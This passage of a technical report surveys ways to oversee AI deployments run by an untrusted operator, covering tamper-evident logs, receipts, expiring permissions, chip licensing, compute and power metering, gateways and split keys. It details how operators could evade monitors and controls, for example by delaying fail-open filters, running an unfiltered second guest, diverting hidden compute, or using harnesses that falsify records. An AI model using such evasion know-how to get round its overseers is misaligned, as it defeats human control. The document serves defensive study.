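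The machines in the group can have TEEs of their own, which makes their answers harder to falsify. They still lose everything in memory if the operator restarts them, so a restarted machine must not rejoin as though the log were new. If too many restart at once, the safe response is to stop until someone investigates. Physical attacks are also a problem when the operator hosts the whole group. The DDRop device makes memory discard a write, so it could plausibly keep a counter at its old value. An overseer should spread the group across sites with different owners.

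*Right to History* describes an earlier, related design called Attested Append-Only Memory, whose only trusted component is a small memory where entries can be added but never changed. With it, a group of machines can reach agreement even if nearly half of them send false messages, compared with nearly a third without it. The overhead is about 4%.

Witnesses already store the latest checkpoint, so an overseer may not need a separate group to do it. The monitor can fetch the checkpoint from them whenever it restarts. This setup also catches an operator who starts two guests from the same saved log, because the witnesses will sign the first continuation and refuse the other.

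### Events that never reach the log

All these defences apply to entries that the monitor wrote, but Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that they can't show that the log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval that doesn't appear in the log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict, even though the claim is true in the first and false in the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same two entries in both histories.

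An auditor can tell the two apart only with a record that the company doesn't write, such as a mail gateway's list of deliveries. If the record of approvals is complete, one unapproved email on that list disproves the claim that every email was approved, but to confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness, the software that runs an AI agent. A harness passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened. The researchers made one harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness's hash chain passed verification every time, but a ledger kept outside the harness, which logged the model's messages and the programs that ran, exposed all 28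 falsifications.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined kept records that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

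Comparing records with the outside ledger worked far better than reading them more carefully. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader noticed about half of the alterations. Another noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered. In runs whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the ledger comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 genuine records.

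The ledger also has to record what happened on the machine, because the harness can send the model false information too. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result. The logged messages then showed the same false pass, but the ledger's record of whether the test program had succeeded revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test failed.

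These results assume that whoever keeps the ledger is honest, and an operator who keeps both records could make them agree. Dai and colleagues suggest checking the ledger against the model provider's own copies, and found that all 708 they retrieved matched exactly. This check works when an agent calls a model run by a different company. In the running case, the model is on the suspect operator's servers, so the second record has to come from someone else.

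### Holding back the response

To prevent the operator from omitting log entries, the guest can withhold each tool call or answer until witnesses have signed a checkpoint that includes its entry. The guest checks the inclusion proof itself. If the operator blocks the log's traffic, the guest releases no output, which people will notice. The operator can still stall the service but can no longer use the model without leaving an entry.

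This rule is only as strong as the TEE that protects it, and it fails if the guest's code can send anything out by another route. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions of their recorder put the component that makes the tool calls in a TEE, so that bypassing the log requires breaking the TEE rather than switching off a setting.

If witnesses sign one checkpoint a second, a tool call waits half a second for a signature on average, plus the network delay. An agent that makes a thousand calls in a row would lose more than eight minutes. Certificate Transparency avoids most of this delay by having the log immediately return a signed promise to add the certificate within a set period. The signed promise is evidence against a log that breaks it, but by then the action has happened. A developer could reasonably wait for confirmation before a payment or a deletion and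 accept a promise before a web search.

Heavy traffic makes it harder to decide whether a system should wait for its log. If it waits, it slows down when the log can't keep up. If it doesn't, it may lose entries, and a hostile operator could overload the log deliberately and blame the missing entries on traffic. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a log stays complete and fast under real load, and finds that earlier work more often addressed how to make logs unchangeable.

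### Receipts and sampling

Users can keep a second set of records. With each answer, the guest gives the user a signed receipt containing a hash of the exchange and its position in the log. An auditor later collects a random sample of receipts and demands an inclusion proof for each. A valid receipt with no matching entry is evidence that someone removed the entry or never added it.

If a fraction *p* of events is missing from the log and the auditor checks *n* random receipts, the chance of finding at least one missing event is

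*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of events are missing, an auditor with 300 receipts has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one missing event. This chance is the same whether the log should hold a hundred thousand events or a hundred million. If only 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs about 3,000 receipts for the same confidence.

Sampling works well against an operator who routinely omits entries, but it is very unlikely to find a single omission. If the operator hides one tool call out of a million, a sample of 300 receipts has a 0.03% chance of including it. If a single omission could matter, the auditor needs the guest to withhold each response until it is logged.

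The formula also assumes that a missing event is as likely to appear in the sample as any other. That requires users who are independent of the operator, and it can fail in several ways:

- The operator may recognise the auditor's test accounts and log everything they do. Receipts should therefore come from ordinary users, and the auditor should choose which ones after the operator has committed to a checkpoint.
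- The operator may give no receipt for an event it intends to hide. Users' software has to reject any answer that arrives without one.
- The users involved may want the event hidden. Someone who asked the model for help with a cyber attack won't send in the receipt.

Suppose 1% of events are missing from the log, but 80% of those belong to customers who will never cooperate. Then only about 0.2% of the receipts the auditor can collect are for missing events, and the chance that a sample of 300 reveals a problem falls from 95% to about 45%. If a company runs a model only for its own staff, management can tell everyone to discard their receipts, so sampling gives no assurance.

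An auditor can sample the traffic directly instead of relying on users. Gloria Z describes a data centre in which all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway. The auditor picks packets at random, so the operator can't tell in advance which ones it will have to account for. For each packet, the operator has to prove that it was included in an earlier Merkle commitment and then reproduce the declared computation. But the auditor has to make sure that no cable bypasses the gateway, which is much more intrusive than collecting receipts.

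### Logging designs for AI agents

The service that receives a tool call is often best placed to record it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the result. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a log with outside witnesses. The owner finds the receipts using a hash of the access token that the agent presented. Even an operator with complete control of the agent can't forge receipts, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys.

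In the running case, an email provider would publish a receipt for every email the model sent, and comparing the receipts with the monitor's log would reveal any missing emails. The developer is the owner, so it could collude with the operator and refuse to decrypt the receipts. But anyone who holds a token can find its entries, so an auditor with the tokens could at least count the emails and compare the total with the log.

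Like other logs, Sello has trouble showing that search results are complete. Whoever answers the search could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: a signed statement that the results are exhaustive, downloading the whole log, or publishing to several independent logs. None of them helps if the agent uses a service that issues no receipts. In May 2026, Figuera reported that no services had adopted Sello and acknowledged that they had little reason to.

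Where no service will cooperate, an overseer can look for an action's effects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares a set of files or other objects before and after an agent's run, then checks the changes against the logged approvals. A change with no approval reveals an action that bypassed the approval step, and an approval with no change reveals a false entry. The overseer would have to record the before and after states independently of the operator. The comparison would also miss an agent that only copied data or undid its changes.

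*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes signing each record inside a TEE and keeping the log outside it. The signed record ties a research proposal to the model, the scoring rules and the resulting score, so nobody can change the score afterwards. But an agency could run the assessment several times, get a validly signed record each time, and file only the one it liked. Witnesses and a wait for confirmation would expose the extra runs. Applicants would also make good receipt holders because they know they applied and have a reason to complain if their assessment is missing.

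The cryptography adds very little to an agent's running time. Hash-chained recording in *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library, was 93 times slower than adding entries to a plain list, but it still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. A single language model step often takes longer than several thousand of these writes.

| Design | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
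| AuditWeave | Hash chain | About 22 microseconds per event |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain checkpoints | 48 microseconds for a typical event, about 30 milliseconds for one in 100, and 512 bytes per event instead of 272 |
| Figuera | Receipts signed by the service | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to verify, and 467 bytes each |
| Dai and colleagues | Ledger outside the harness | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the records it checks, or 1.08 times at minimum |

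These figures exclude most of the delay from involving outsiders. Figuera's benchmark used a simulated log on the same laptop, and Bindschaedler and colleagues left out the blockchain's response time. Both workloads were mostly or entirely artificial. Waiting for a distant witness would probably take longer than all the hashing and signing combined.

Logs of an AI system's actions can contain private information, so several designs separate the contents of entries from the proof that the log is intact. aiAuthZ can make an old entry's contents unreadable while keeping its hash in the chain, so readers can still verify the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, which lets an operator disclose three entries out of a thousand. But a hostile operator could claim to have lost the contents or the keys, and the checkpoint would then prove that an entry had existed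 without showing what it contained. An auditor who expects this should keep encrypted copies of all entries and ensure that someone other than the operator has the keys.

Official guidance mostly leaves companies in control of the logs that concern them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers of AI agents to set up tamper-evidence and log protection. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Zhao recommends that standards name a second log writer, such as a mail gateway or the server that issues permissions, for every important type of action. In Zhao's worked example, other teams at the same firm run both the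 gateway and the server. That is adequate for an overseer who suspects the agent or the team that operates it, but an overseer who suspects the firm needs a second writer outside the firm.

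## What the operator still controls: availability, routing and unreported computation

Even if the guest's memory stays private, its attestation reports are genuine, and nobody can alter its log undetected, the operator can still deny service, as NVIDIA acknowledges. The operator supplies the electricity, the network and the machines. It also decides which machine handles each user's requests and what other computation runs in the building.

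### Failing open and failing closed

An operator who can't corrupt a safety mechanism can usually still interrupt it. If the mechanism *fails open*, the AI system keeps working without it, and the operator has an unsupervised model. If it *fails closed*, the system stops as well, leaving the operator with an idle server.

The table applies this to the running case, assuming that the filter now has its own guest.

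| What the operator does | If the mechanism fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the filter's guest | The inference engine waits briefly, then sends the answer unscored | The engine sends nothing without a score |
| Cuts the monitor off from its witnesses | The model carries on and the monitor stores up entries | Tool calls wait until witnesses have signed |
| Blocks the stop message | The model keeps running | The model stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run |

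The operator can bypass a fail-open filter just by delaying it. If the engine stops waiting for the filter after two seconds, a three-second delay lets a chosen answer through, and the records show only that the filter was slow.

Developers have a good reason to let mechanisms fail open, because otherwise a filter that crashes for ten minutes would take down the whole service. Failing closed also lets anyone who can disrupt the overseer's systems stop the model, which could be dangerous if a hospital depends on it. A compromise is to let the model answer questions but not use its tools while the monitor is unavailable. Whichever rule the developer chooses has to be in the guest's measured code, or the operator could change it.

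### A permission that expires

The shut-off switch in the running case fails open because silence means "carry on". The developer can reverse this by letting the model run only while it has a recent permission. Suppose each permission lasts an hour and the guest asks for a new one every ten minutes:

1. The guest generates a nonce and notes the reading on its time counter. It sends the nonce and a fresh attestation report to the developer's permission service.
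2. The service checks the report and signs a reply containing the nonce and the duration, one hour.
3. The guest checks the signature and the nonce. It sets the expiry for one hour after the reading it noted in the first step.
4. If the counter reaches the expiry before a newer permission arrives, the guest stops the inference engine and erases the weights and their key from memory.

The developer stops the model by no longer signing permissions. The operator can't keep it running by blocking messages, because the guest needs a message to continue. Saving a permission for later doesn't work either, because the hour starts when the guest requests it.

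A key service can't take a key back from a running guest. Giving the key an expiry addresses this, but the expiry still depends on the guest's attested code erasing the key on time.

The developer has to choose between a fast stop and protection against outages. If a permission lasts *L* and the guest renews it every *r*, stopping the model can take as long as *L*, and the model is sure to survive any outage shorter than *L* − *r*. One-hour permissions with ten-minute renewals tolerate outages of up to 50 minutes. One-day permissions with hourly renewals tolerate up to 23 hours, but the developer might then wait a full day for the model to stop. Running several permission services at different sites would make outages rarer, though each site that holds the signing key is another place an attacker could steal it from.

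The operator may also try to manipulate the clock. If the permission gave an expiry date, the host could supply a false date. Setting a duration instead avoids this if the guest has a time counter that the hypervisor can't change, as on newer AMD processors. Without one, the host might slow the clock until an hour lasted a week. The permission could instead cover a fixed number of answers, say 100,000, which makes the clock irrelevant. But the operator could then save some answers to use after the developer withdrew the model, so it would be safer to limit both the time and the number of answers.

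Expiring permissions and new encryption keys don't help if the operator has already copied the decrypted weights, because it can run the copy in an ordinary guest that doesn't check for permission. A colluding developer has the weights from the start. Expiring permissions therefore suit a developer who distrusts its cloud provider or customer, but do very little for an inspector who distrusts the developer.

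### Licensing the chip instead of the model

Copied weights still need a chip to run on, and *offline licensing* requires the chip itself to be licensed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that each allow a set amount of computation, which a meter on the chip counts. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another licence.

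The design has to prevent three kinds of cheating:

- **Forging a licence.** The issuer signs each licence, and the chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify.
- **Using a licence twice.** Licences have rising numbers, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used.
- **Using one licence on many chips.** Each licence names the permanent identity number of a single chip.

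The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and roughly proportional to the operations used in training.

The size of a licence matters for the same reason as the length of a permission, because an operator can use up its current allowance after the issuer refuses a new one. If a site has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and every chip has a licence for 30 days at full speed, the site can still do 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 26 times the "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations that Gloria Z takes from a treaty proposed by the research organisation MIRI. To keep the site's total remaining allowance below that threshold, each licence could cover only about 28 hours at full speed.

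The operator owns the chip and may tamper with the meter, get around the slowdown, or attack the mechanism while the power is off. The chip therefore needs secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some processors, but O'Gara and colleagues say research on licensing AI chips is at an early stage. A licence limits only how much a chip computes, so a licensed chip will run a model with or without its filter.

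### Sending chosen users to a different machine

Attestation stops the operator from sending users to a weakened copy of the guest, as long as their devices reject unapproved guests. But the operator could attach an interposer to one server, run the approved guest on it, and direct a particular journalist's requests there. Compromising one machine in a thousand is much more useful if the operator can choose which users to send to that machine.

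Gloria Z calls the protection against this *non-targetability*, and suggests relays and hiding information about the sender. A relay is a server run by a separate company. The user's device encrypts a request for the guest and sends it through the relay, which has the user's network address but can't read the request. The operator receives the request without the address, so it has trouble telling which request is the journalist's. A public release log like Apple's already rules out a special build for one person.

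The device could also choose a machine at random from those that have passed attestation. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised, each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. Over 700 requests, each to a new random machine, the chance of reaching it at least once is about even. A device that always uses the same machine has only a 0.1% chance of any exposure, but if that machine is compromised, every request is exposed. The operator could also claim that the other machines are busy until the device picks the compromised one, so the device should treat repeated refusals as suspicious.

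Even with a relay, the time and length of a request or an account number visible to the operator may identify the sender. Gloria Z suggests checking access with a signature from a separate authorisation service, so that nobody has to link a user's identity to their data. The relay company also has to be independent of the operator. If one government can give orders to both, they can combine what they know.

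Non-targetability also helps auditors, because the operator can't give special treatment to test requests that look like everyone else's. But it makes some monitoring harder, since a monitor that looks for patterns across requests has to link the ones that came from the same account. The device can put an account number inside the encrypted request, where the monitor can read it but the operator can't.

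All these protections assume that users want the approved guest. If the operator offered an unfiltered guest, someone who wants help with a cyber attack would use software that skips the attestation check.

### The second guest

An operator with the unencrypted weights can start an unfiltered guest beside the approved one. The approved guest's attestation stays valid because, as Gloria Z points out, the guests are isolated and have no information about each other.

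The operator could also use the second guest to train a new model. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that secretly diverts 1% of its capacity:

- The whole site performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- The hidden 1% performs 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- It reaches 10²⁴ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

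Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a very rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the hidden GPUs always run at full speed. Real training is slower because chips wait for data and for each other. *Utilisation* is the fraction of its theoretical maximum speed that a chip achieves, and halving it doubles the training time.

| Utilisation | Days to reach 10²⁴ with 1% hidden | Days with 5% hidden |
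|---|---|---|
| 100% | 116 | 23 |
| 50% | 231 | 46 |
| 40% | 289 | 58 |
| 30% | 386 | 77 |

An overseer who assumes 30% utilisation would expect an operator diverting 1% of the site's capacity to need over a year to perform 10²⁴ hidden operations, but an operator who achieves 50% would finish in under eight months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best possible utilisation as an open research problem. A cautious overseer would assume full utilisation and, to rule out 10²⁴ hidden operations in a year, would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the site's capacity.

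Serving an unfiltered model takes far less hardware than training one. A single server with eight GPUs, 0.08% of this site, may be enough to run a stolen model for a small group of customers. A limit on total operations is therefore much better suited to catching secret training than to catching a model served without its filter.

### Attestation and counters on every chip

Gloria Z lists completeness as a problem with no settled design. The simplest proposal requires every chip in the building to attest that it is running approved code. An operator who permanently set aside 100 GPUs for secret training would then have 100 chips that could not truthfully attest to this.

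The overseer needs a full list of chips, since nobody will challenge a chip that isn't on it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without one, operators could report selectively. The overseer also needs to know what runs between challenges. An operator could shut down the approved guest after it attests, run something else for six hours, and restart the guest before the next challenge. Frequent challenges at random times make this riskier for the operator. The monitor could also write a log entry every minute, so that a shutdown would leave a gap. But a processor can run several guests at once, so the approved guest could attest and log on time while receiving only part of the machine's capacity.

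A usage counter would cover the time between challenges. The chip would keep a running total of its work and sign it with its own unique key. If the total rose by much more in a month than the declared work required, the overseer would know that the operator had left some work undeclared.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even NVIDIA's H100 has no built-in tamper-evident log of its use, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Detailed counters can also reveal secrets that a guest is processing. Publishing a daily total would probably be much safer than publishing a reading every millisecond.

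### Testing what is in a GPU's memory

Monfared and colleagues looked for tests that work even if both the host and the GPU are untrustworthy. In their memory-residency test, the overseer fills much of a GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. The overseer then sends a nonce at an unpredictable moment, and the GPU must quickly return the result of a calculation that combines the nonce with data read from scattered locations in memory. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for another model, the data has to travel back over a slower connection and the answer arrives late.

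With 60 GB of data on an H100, the delay was over 350 milliseconds, large enough to measure easily. Language models also ran on the GPU during the test. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit beside the test data, so some of the data spilled into main memory and the response slowed noticeably. The paper doesn't calculate how often the test would give a false alarm or miss a violation.

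The test uses very little power and barely slows other work, but an honest operator loses 60 GB of expensive memory. Gloria Z suggests testing instead for data the operator claims to have loaded, such as the model's weights, which would have to be in memory anyway. The overseer would then know that the declared model was loaded, but the operator could use any spare memory for a smaller hidden model.

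An operator could also answer the challenge from a different GPU. The test includes a calculation whose rounding errors reveal the type of GPU, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same type. An overseer should therefore challenge every GPU at the same time, so that one spare GPU can't answer for many others. Even then, the test measures what is in memory, not how hard the chip is working.

### Re-running declared work

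In *Compute accounting*, the operator declares each job and commits to hashes of its model, inputs and outputs. The overseer picks some jobs at random, repeats them on a trusted machine, and compares the results. If they match, the overseer can be fairly confident that the declared jobs are real. The overseer then subtracts the operations needed for all the declared jobs from the site's total capacity to get the most computation the operator could have hidden.

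Matching the results is hard because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different runs. The overseer has to control the causes of these differences or accept small mismatches. It also needs a cluster that both sides trust for the repeat runs.

The total can be misleading even if every sampled job matches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the chips save memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. An honest operator would then appear to be hiding a third of its work. If the overseer allows for this, a dishonest operator could store the results and use the spare third for something else. An overseer trying to rule out a 1% diversion can't tolerate that much uncertainty, so the declaration has to cover how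 the job ran as well as what it produced.

Operators could also hide work inside a declared job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that an operator could smuggle in extra computation through inputs presented as training data. Repeating the job to check it would repeat the hidden computation, so the results would match. The overseer therefore has to examine the data and code, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats reliable tests for this kind of deception as unfinished research.

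### Metering the network

A *network tap* intercepts the data that chips send each other, so the overseer can compare it with the declared work. Training a large model across hundreds of GPUs requires so much communication that it would be difficult to disguise as ordinary inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says overseers could add taps to existing chips, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. It also lists analyzing the traffic as an open problem, because the overseer has to show that the cluster ran *only* the declared work.

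Taps are less useful if the hidden work needs little communication. O'Gara and colleagues warn that newer training methods can work over slower connections between separate groups of chips. Operators could also avoid the direct links between GPUs by sending data through the server's main processor. A small unfiltered model might run entirely on one GPU, leaving no traffic between GPUs for a tap to record.

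### Metering the power

An overseer can put its own meter on a power cable without relying on the operator's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so the meter's readings might help the overseer estimate how many operations were run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how many operations an operator could hide from such a meter.

The energy per operation depends on the format and values of the numbers, and the operator controls both. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation could add as little as 0.51 picojoules. The operator can therefore do its declared work at the low end of the range, let the overseer assume the high end, and use the difference for hidden work. Variation in the GPU's idle power makes hidden work even harder to detect.

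If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the GPU's capacity, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of that capacity, is roughly the smaller of

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The first expression is the limit set by energy, including 0.26 for the uncertainty in idle power. The second is the limit set by the time left on the chip, doubled because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16, so the meter can't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do in the declared format.

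An operator may be unable to achieve all the favourable conditions at once, but one constructed schedule hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest extra requirements, which included letting the overseer re-run the declared work in the same operating conditions. If that figure held for the 10,000-GPU site, the operator could still reach 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 20 days. Power metering is therefore a weak way to count operations, even with those requirements in place.

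Power metering is better for identifying the type of work. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre and searched for this rhythm, allowing it to drift. When the operator made no effort to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

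Drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle hid training best. This concealed it in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, the irregular schedule also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result, a serious burden for an operator with limited hidden capacity. But all the power readings were simulated, and the hidden training had replaced a job that accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so the results don't show that a meter on the whole building could detect a diversion of 1%.

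A meter on each GPU gives a much clearer signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitor trained only on current from the declared work, including idle time, flagged anything different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

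These results depend on an honest recording of the declared work, which the overseer has to make on the operator's hardware. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It still caught over 99% of openly run training, so a simple test would have missed the fault. The overseer has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. It also needs recordings from several days, because a monitor using references from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of normal inference on other days.

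The experiment used one GPU and a small model, and the operator didn't adapt its behaviour to the monitor. Kimpson also didn't test the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors, which mixes a light form of training with other work. One of those detectors identified 97% of ordinary workloads correctly but caught only 48% to 88% of training disguised this way, until its designers added a second test.

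The second guest in the running case could be harder to recognise than any of these disguises. An unfiltered copy of the declared model does almost the same arithmetic as the filtered one, so its current draw would probably look like permitted inference. Kimpson tested hidden training but not hidden inference. To catch the copy, an overseer would have to notice that the site was doing more inference than it had declared, which is hard to measure with a power meter alone.

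## Control that does not rest on the operator's platform

An overseer's own power meter gives only a blurred picture of what a data centre is computing, but the operator can't reprogram it. The filter, monitor and shut-off switch in the running case are much more precise, and they all run on the operator's machines. A general argument concludes that they can't constrain the operator:

1. Whoever controls what a mechanism depends on can defeat the mechanism.
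2. A mechanism that runs on a platform depends on that platform.
3. The operator controls the platform.
4. Therefore a mechanism that runs on the platform can't bind the operator.

This argument holds on an ordinary server. It holds for availability on any server, because every program needs the operator's electricity. For other purposes the second premise is too broad, since a mechanism can depend on the platform for some things but not others. For example, a signed stop message needs the operator's network to arrive, but its signature is valid no matter who carries it.

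### How far the argument reaches

The third premise may not hold under confidential computing, which divides control of the machine between the operator and the chip vendor. A filter in a TEE depends on both, so the operator alone shouldn't be able to change its threshold. But an operator with an interposer can bypass this division, and a government that can give orders to both companies controls the whole machine.

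The argument also shows only that an operator *can* defeat a mechanism, and fear of discovery may stop it from trying. If cheating is worth *G* to the operator, the penalty is *F* and the chance of detection is *p*, cheating leaves the operator worse off on average when *pF* > *G*. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard, using nuclear inspection as its model. Under this standard, operators may be able to tamper with the hardware, but tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

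The evidence has to reach the overseer by a route the operator doesn't control. Otherwise, the original argument applies to the detector too. Someone also has to be able to impose the penalty, which is doubtful if the operator is following its own government's orders.

Finally, a defence that an operator can break may still be too expensive to break. The same paper divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly modify firmware or exploit mistakes in licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups could extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt a check by briefly changing the voltage. States can open a chip in a laboratory and rewire it with an ion beam. Even a state couldn't plausibly do that to thousands of chips, so the paper treats a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the greater concern.

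Cost is therefore a good defence against attacks that repeat expensive work on every chip, but a poor one against cheap interposers. The parts for one DDRop device cost $159, so the parts to put one in every eight-GPU server at a 10,000-GPU site would cost about $200,000, which is very little for anyone who can afford the GPUs.

A narrower version of the argument still holds after these replies. No mechanism can constrain a party that controls everything the mechanism depends on, so an overseer needs mechanisms that depend on something the operator does not control.

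### Keys, approvals and tools on the overseer's machine

The overseer can keep the decisive step on its own machine. The key service and the expiring permissions already do this for starting and stopping the model, and the developer can treat the model's tools in the same way. Suppose the model sends emails from the developer's domain. Instead of storing the mail password in the guest, the developer keeps it on a *gateway*, a server in its own office:

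1. The guest sends the gateway the recipient's address and the full text of the email.
2. The gateway records the request in its own log and checks it against a set of rules.
3. If the recipient is new or the email concerns a payment, a member of the safety team has to approve it.
4. The gateway logs in to the mail server and sends the email.

An operator who completely controls the guest can forge requests, but can't send a blocked email from the developer's domain or delete the gateway's record of the attempt. Omega's orchestrator does a similar job, but it runs on the operator's machine and depends on SEV-SNP to protect it.

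The gateway controls only actions that need something the developer holds. It can't stop the operator from using its own account to send the model's email, or from running the model's code on another server. A compromised guest could also send requests that look harmless, so the person approving them should read the request itself and not the model's summary.

Human approval takes a lot of staff time. If the model makes 100,000 tool calls a day and 1% of them each need a minute of human review, the safety team has almost 17 hours of reviewing to do every day. A team under pressure to work faster will probably start approving calls without reading them.

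Answers to users are harder to control because the operator can deliver them directly. The developer could run the filter on its own machines, sign each answer that passes, and have users' software reject unsigned answers. This adds a network trip to each answer and requires some GPUs for the filter, though far fewer than the main model needs. Like attestation, signing doesn't stop users who want unfiltered answers.

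The developer now operates the gateway, and its staff can change the rules. This arrangement is acceptable for a developer who distrusts its cloud provider. A regulator who distrusts the developer would need to run the gateway itself, and the developer would have to let the regulator hold its passwords and read its emails.

### Splitting a decision between operators

A decision can also depend on several operators, so that none of them controls it alone. The developer could use a standard method called secret sharing to split the key to the weights into three shares, one for each of three operators. Any two shares reconstruct the key, and a single share reveals nothing about it.

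Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being hostile, and their hostility is independent. The chance that at least two are hostile, and can therefore release the key improperly, is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes all three shares. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 2.7%

Most of the risk now comes from the flaw. Requiring all three shares would barely reduce that risk and would let any one hostile operator block the key by withholding its share.

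| Shares needed | Improper release, no shared flaw | Improper release, 2% shared flaw | Hostile operators can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator holds the key | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14% |

Shared flaws are quite likely. Three cloud providers may use the same hypervisor, buy the same processors or answer to the same government. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys, which could come from different chip vendors. Using different vendors would have helped against Fabricked, which affected AMD's processors, but not against TEE.fail, which worked on both Intel's and AMD's.

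Splitting control among operators suits small, exact decisions such as releasing a key, signing a stop order or confirming a log entry. It doesn't protect what happens after the decision. For example, once two operators have released their shares of a key, the whole key is in a guest on one operator's machine, and that operator can try to extract it.

Splitting the model's computation would avoid this. In *secure multiparty computation*, each party works on fragments of the data that reveal nothing on their own. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), the method adds significant overhead, much of it from communication between the parties.

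The developer could instead run the whole model at three operators and accept any answer that two agree on. That triples the cost, and small rounding differences can make honest operators return different answers. It also makes theft more likely, because all three have the weights and there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is hostile.

States could share control over large training runs by using chips that start a run only after all the governments in a group, or a majority of them, have signed a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. It found no prototype and rates the idea as speculative. The designers would still have to decide who belongs to the group, who looks after the keys, and what happens if a member doesn't reply.

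### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference is mathematical evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. The operator generates the proof on its own hardware, but the overseer doesn't have to trust that hardware, because a false claim has a negligible chance of passing the overseer's check. Proofs of inference are the clearest exception to the argument's second premise.

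*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main parts of the proof system. The model's owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights. When the operator runs the model, it also commits to the intermediate values of the calculation. The proof must then show that all these values are consistent with one another.

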